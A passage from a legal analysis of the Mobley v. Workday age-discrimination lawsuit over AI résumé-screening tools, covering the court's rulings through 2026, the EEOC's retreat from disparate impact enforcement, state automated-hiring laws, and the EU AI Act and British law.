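| Intentional discrimination by race and age | Dismissed | Knowing that a tool has a bad effect is not the same as intending it |
| Helping employers to break California law | Dismissed, with permission to amend | Mobley had not alleged that any particular employer discriminated |

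The agent theory rests on the federal statutes' definition of "employer", which includes "any agent of" an employer. Appeals courts elsewhere had already held that an agent is liable in its own right if an employer gives it a job that employers traditionally do themselves. Lin found that rejecting applicants is such a job, whether a person or a program does it. She relied on an earlier case in which an outside administrator calculated retirement benefits from tables that favoured men. She reasoned that, under Workday's argument, the administrator could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculations.

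Workday replied that the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, had rejected liability for agents. Lin read that decision as protecting individual supervisors, who have limited resources and whose employers are liable anyway. She also said Workday's position would leave a gap. If a vendor knowingly sold a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges to employers who were unaware of this, the employers would not have intended to discriminate. Nobody would then be liable for intentional discrimination unless the vendor was.

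The theory does not cover all software. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and discards everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the employer chose the rule. Workday's liability therefore depends on how far its tools go beyond applying rules the employer chose. A program that selects the résumés that look most like a good match goes much further than one that only applies an employer's requirement for a nursing licence.

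Employers remain liable for their own selection methods after the ruling. But Mobley sued only the vendor. An applicant rejected by the same tool at 100 firms could bring one case against the vendor instead of 100 separate ones.

### The age collective

A collective action lets people with similar claims sue together if each of them chooses to join. Lin provisionally approved one for the age claim in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). It is open to people aged 40 and over who applied through Workday's platform on or after 24 September 2020 and "were denied employment recommendations". Under her definition, this means that Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and that result either reached the employer or was an automatic rejection.

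One of the tools at issue, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in a job posting with those in a résumé and reports the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday argued that it does not recommend anyone, so the collective had no members. Lin answered that the company's website advertised AI-driven "job recommendations", and that a low score could count as the denial of a recommendation even if the software cannot reject anybody by itself. She left the parties to work out whether a "good" score could count too.

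Workday also said that each customer decides whether to turn the AI on, and that the AI's effect will vary between workforces. Lin accepted that there might be no disparity at some employers. But she thought the applicants still shared the central question of whether the recommendation system has a disparate impact on people over 40, and that it could be answered for all of them with one body of evidence. That may be difficult in practice, because combining applicants for different jobs can distort the comparison, and this case could combine applicants to thousands of employers.

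Finally, Workday pointed out that some plaintiffs lacked the minimum qualifications for some of the jobs, and that some had received interviews or offers. Lin held that neither fact mattered at such an early stage. The plaintiffs allege that they had to compete on unequal terms, and a person can suffer that harm without being the best candidate. Qualifications may matter later, when the court decides who is owed money.

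This kind of approval requires little proof, and its only direct result is that the court notifies people who might want to join. KEYT reported that Workday called the order a "preliminary, procedural ruling" that relied on allegations and not evidence, which is a fair description. More than 15,000 people joined. Workday had warned that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period and that notices might invite hundreds of millions of people to sue.

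### The rulings of 2026

Lin rejected the most serious legal challenge to the age claim in March 2026. Workday had asked her to follow the two federal appeals courts that allow only employees, not job applicants, to bring disparate impact claims under the age discrimination statute. It argued that Congress's failed attempt to amend the statute to cover applicants implied that the existing text does not cover them. HR Dive (2026) reports that Lin disagreed, noting that the Supreme Court has rejected similar arguments. She was also persuaded by the EEOC's longstanding view that the statute covers applicants, though that view is not binding.

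Workday wanted the Ninth Circuit to review this ruling immediately, but Lin refused in July because an appeal would not "materially advance the ultimate termination of the litigation", according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026). Workday could still raise the question on appeal after a final judgment. If the plaintiffs lost that appeal, the claims of all 15,000 people would end, however strong their evidence.

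In June Lin allowed claims under California's discrimination statute, including claims by people who live and applied for jobs outside the state. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, explain that the plaintiffs had alleged that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Lin also relied on a 2023 decision of the state's highest court, under which an employer's agent is directly liable for its own actions, so the plaintiffs need not first prove that one of Workday's customers broke the law. The reasoning could also apply to the many other technology companies with headquarters in California.

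In the same order, Lin allowed a claim about proxies to proceed. One plaintiff, Jill Hughes, alleges that hiring tools can infer poor health from medical leave or gaps in employment history. Lin had dismissed an earlier version of Hughes's disability claim in March because it included no facts about how the software would do this. Lin also dismissed a claim of bias against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs had added it without permission, so she did not consider its merits.

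### Did Workday's tools score the plaintiffs?

On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify a class action, which would generally cover everyone who fits its definition without requiring them to join. Workday opposed this on 10 November and, in a second filing, asked her to break up the age collective (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). Few people could afford to sue individually over a job they didn't get, but according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, a win for Workday on the second request would turn the collective into individual suits.

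Workday says there is "no evidence" that its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the overwhelming majority of the 15,000. The plaintiffs' declarations describe applications to 112 employers that had turned on one of the disputed AI features and nearly 500 that had not. Workday adds that the plaintiffs report the same result from both groups, either rejection or silence.

The first point is strong, because a person has no claim about a model that never scored their application. The second is weaker, because most applications fail wherever people send them. Columbus' BIN 1230 reports that the plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, say people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024 and employers made more than 27 million offers. That is about 7.6 offers per 100 applications. Even if the tool were badly biased, most people would have rejections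 from both kinds of employer. A useful comparison would need selection rates for older and younger applicants at each kind of employer.

The same figures show that one person's record can prove little. If every application had a 7.6 per cent chance of an offer, independently of the others, about one in 2,700 people who sent 100 applications would receive no offers. Real applicants' prospects vary, and the same weaknesses often count against them each time, so long runs of rejection must be considerably more common. Lin treated Mobley's 100 rejections as comparable to 100 similar applicants failing at one employer. That was enough to let Mobley look for evidence, but it would be a poor substitute for a comparison between groups.

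The plaintiffs do not seem to have that comparison for age. Workday says their expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained does not include it, and that the expert declined to give an opinion on what caused any disparity. Columbus' BIN 1230, reporting on the request for a class action, gives the number of applications but no selection rates for any group. The expert's statistics on race and sex, if they are sound, could support the class but not the age collective.

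Workday also argues that the three disputed features came from two companies that trained them on different data. One is Candidate Skills Match, and the other two, Spotlight and Fetch, came with HiredScore, which Workday bought in 2024. Fetch suggests past applicants to recruiters. Spotlight considers more than skills, including location, years of experience, education and field of study, according to PPC Land's *Workday faces bigger discrimination lawsuit*. A disparity in Spotlight would therefore be weak evidence of one in Candidate Skills Match. Workday further argues that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to judge whether Workday acted as an agent separately for each job. If Lin agrees, the agent theory could remain valid but be too expensive for most applicants to use.

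Some of the missing evidence exists but is hard to get. At the 2025 hearing, Workday confirmed that it can see which customers have turned on AI features and, with a customer's consent, the score Candidate Skills Match gave an applicant. Lin thought graduation years could often stand in for age. But in May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler, who handles disputes over evidence in the case, ruled that Workday does not control its customers' applicant data and does not have to hand it over. Maatman and colleagues note that some customers had meanwhile told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for it.

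Beeler also let Workday withhold the results of its bias tests. Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, so attorney-client privilege covered the results. The plaintiffs objected that Workday advertises its testing, but Beeler held that merely mentioning the tests outside court does not waive the privilege. Maatman and colleagues, who advise employers, recommend that companies organise their testing in the same way. This arrangement makes testing safer for a company that might find a problem, but it also lets a vendor truthfully tell the public that it tests for bias while withholding the results from the people suing it.

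Delays by the plaintiffs' lawyers may have added to the difficulty. In January 2026, a week before their request for a class action was due, they asked for six more months. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California records their explanation that they had postponed nearly all their depositions because Workday had produced documents late or incompletely. Lin said the evidence suggested the lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel", according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. She will hear arguments on the class and the collective on 9 March 2027.

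A newer case may avoid these problems by relying on consumer-reporting law, which gives people rights over certain reports compiled about them. Applicants in California accuse another vendor, Eightfold AI, of compiling such reports on them from outside sources without their knowledge and ranking them by "likelihood of success", HR Dive reports. They would have to show that the law covers Eightfold's rankings, but not that the rankings treat any group worse.

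### The federal government steps back

The EEOC filed a brief supporting Mobley early in his case, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). The government has since turned against disparate impact claims like his. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact law and instructed the EEOC to review its open cases (Executive Order 14281). In September the commission told its staff to close every investigation that rested on disparate impact.

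According to the order, disparate impact liability treats almost any difference in outcomes as unlawful, and so pushes employers to consider race when they should be hiring on merit. This repeats the quota argument, which the Justice Department later put in constitutional terms. The order exaggerates the doctrine, since an employer can justify unequal selection rates. Its concern about pressure on employers is more serious, because it may cost an employer less to avoid a lawsuit than to win one.

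Opponents of the retreat have based their arguments on the text of the statutes and the agency's duties. Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* reports that AARP, which represents older Americans, filed a brief in Mobley's case defending applicants' right to bring disparate impact claims under the age statute. Leah Cross, a former Amazon delivery driver, sued the EEOC after it dropped her case under the September instruction. She had complained that Amazon's delivery quotas left drivers no time for toilet breaks and that this was harder on women. In her suit, she argued that the commission could not refuse to investigate a whole category of discrimination that the law covers.

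A federal judge dismissed Cross's suit in November 2025 without deciding whether she was right. Maatman and colleagues explain that he found she had no standing, since courts generally cannot order the executive branch to investigate more, and suggested that she sue Amazon directly. Disparate impact remains in the text of Title VII, and only Congress or the Supreme Court could end the right to sue over it. People who have filed a complaint with the EEOC can still go to court once the commission gives them notice of their right to sue.

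For people rejected by software, though, losing an EEOC investigation may matter more than losing the government's support in court. The EEOC can demand an employer's hiring records before anyone files a lawsuit, while a rejected applicant usually cannot. Without selection rates, it is hard to know whether there are grounds to sue. The obstacles in Mobley's case suggest how much a private plaintiff may have to spend to find out.

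Other changes would leave applicants with less guidance and evidence. The EEOC plans to rescind the 1978 guidelines on employee selection, the source of the four-fifths rule. Title VII would stay the same, but employers and courts would lose the most widely used description of how to prove that a test is job related. The EEOC has also moved to end the reports in which larger private employers count their workers by race, sex and type of job, so future plaintiffs may be unable to request them. In May 2026 Beeler ordered Workday to hand over its own reports, because it uses the AI tools it sells and the reports could show whether it knew of any disparity.

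### What the states require

States can enforce their own discrimination laws whatever the EEOC does. Several have also written rules specifically about automated hiring, which differ in whom they hold responsible.

California's rules, in force since October 2025, apply its existing discrimination law to automated decision systems. They define an employer's agent to include someone who performs a traditional function of the employer, such as screening applicants, including by using software. This definition is close to Lin's reading of the federal statutes. Employers must keep the data from these systems for four years. Courts may also consider whether a company tested for bias, how good the tests were and what it did about the results. A company that wants credit for its testing will probably have to disclose the tests, which would make it harder to claim the privilege that protected Workday.

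Illinois amended its Human Rights Act, effective January 2026, to prohibit employers from using AI in hiring in a way that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group. Employers must tell people when they use AI for such decisions. The amendment also forbids using ZIP codes as a proxy for a protected group. That ban is simple to apply to a model that takes ZIP codes as an input, but it does not cover the many other features that carry similar information, such as an applicant's college.

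According to Mills, Connecticut's Senate Bill 5 took effect on 1 October 2026 and stops employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. Mills calls it the strictest provision on employers' liability in any state. It may change less than that suggests, because federal law already makes it hard for an employer to escape liability by saying that it left the decision to someone else's software. Lin based part of her 2024 ruling on that principle. Showing that a model is job related is a different argument from blaming the AI, because it defends the model on its merits.

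Colorado took the most ambitious approach with a 2024 act that placed duties on both the developers of high-risk systems and the companies that use them. The act left enforcement to the state's attorney general instead of private lawsuits. Legislators then postponed its start from February to the end of June 2026. HR Dive reported in March 2026 that the act would require employers to take "reasonable care" to protect people from discrimination. Because this duty concerns what a company did to prevent harm, a careful employer could comply and still have unequal selection rates.

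The federal government has tried to limit these laws. A budget bill included a moratorium on state AI regulation until the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. That December President Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order singled out Colorado's act, on the grounds that a ban on "algorithmic discrimination" might force models to give false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. It also directed the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, to issue a statement on when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs.

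The order's objection is strongest against a state that demands equal outcomes where groups differ in the trait being predicted. It is weak where the label is wrong, because a better label can make results both more equal and more accurate, as it did with the health-cost program. An executive order also can't repeal a state statute. Overriding one would take an act of Congress, a valid federal rule or a court decision, and a general ban on employment discrimination would be hard to override because Title VII expressly leaves room for state law.

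### The European Union and Britain

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies even if no one has proved discrimination. It classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk and divides responsibility for it between the vendor and the employer.

| | Vendor ("provider") | Employer ("deployer") |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Manage risks, examine the training data for likely bias and document how the system works | Tell workers and their representatives, if the system will affect them |
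| During use | Monitor how the system performs after sale | Have competent people oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months |
| Towards applicants | Design the system so that people can oversee and override it | Tell them that it is helping to make decisions about them |

Some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks are exempt from the high-risk category, but not if they profile people. Since scoring a résumé normally involves profiling, an employer can't avoid the rules by having a recruiter make the final decision, as many have done in New York City. The act also lets vendors process sensitive data such as ethnicity, under strict conditions, when they need it to detect and correct bias. American developers have no such express permission and must rely on disputed interpretations of Title VII.

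The act sets no minimum impact ratio, so a vendor could examine its data carefully, document what it found and still sell a tool that selects fewer women. National authorities can fine companies up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for breaching these duties, but the money does not go to applicants. A rejected applicant who wants compensation must still bring a claim under equality law. The documentation the act requires could help with that claim, and so could the applicant's right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them.

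The main duties for hiring systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest, because the technical standards that companies would use to comply were not ready. Since February 2025, employers have been banned from using AI to infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission's guidance extends this ban to recruitment, so employers may not use AI to score candidates on how enthusiastic they look in a video interview.

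Britain has no equivalent act and relies on the Equality Act 2010 and data protection law. Under the Equality Act, an employer is liable for what its agents do with its authority, and the agent can be liable too. Whether a software vendor counts as an agent is an open question, as it was in the United States before Mobley sued. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has powers a rejected applicant lacks, including the power to audit vendors. In 2024 it reported that some recruitment tools let employers filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics and others inferred people's sex and ethnicity from their names.

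The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it easier for British companies to take significant decisions about people entirely by computer. A company that does this must tell people about the decision and let them contest it and ask for a human to step in. These safeguards apply only if no human was meaningfully involved in the decision. An employer whose recruiters approve nearly everything the software recommends may say that the recruiters were involved, and a court or the regulator would have to decide whether their involvement was meaningful.
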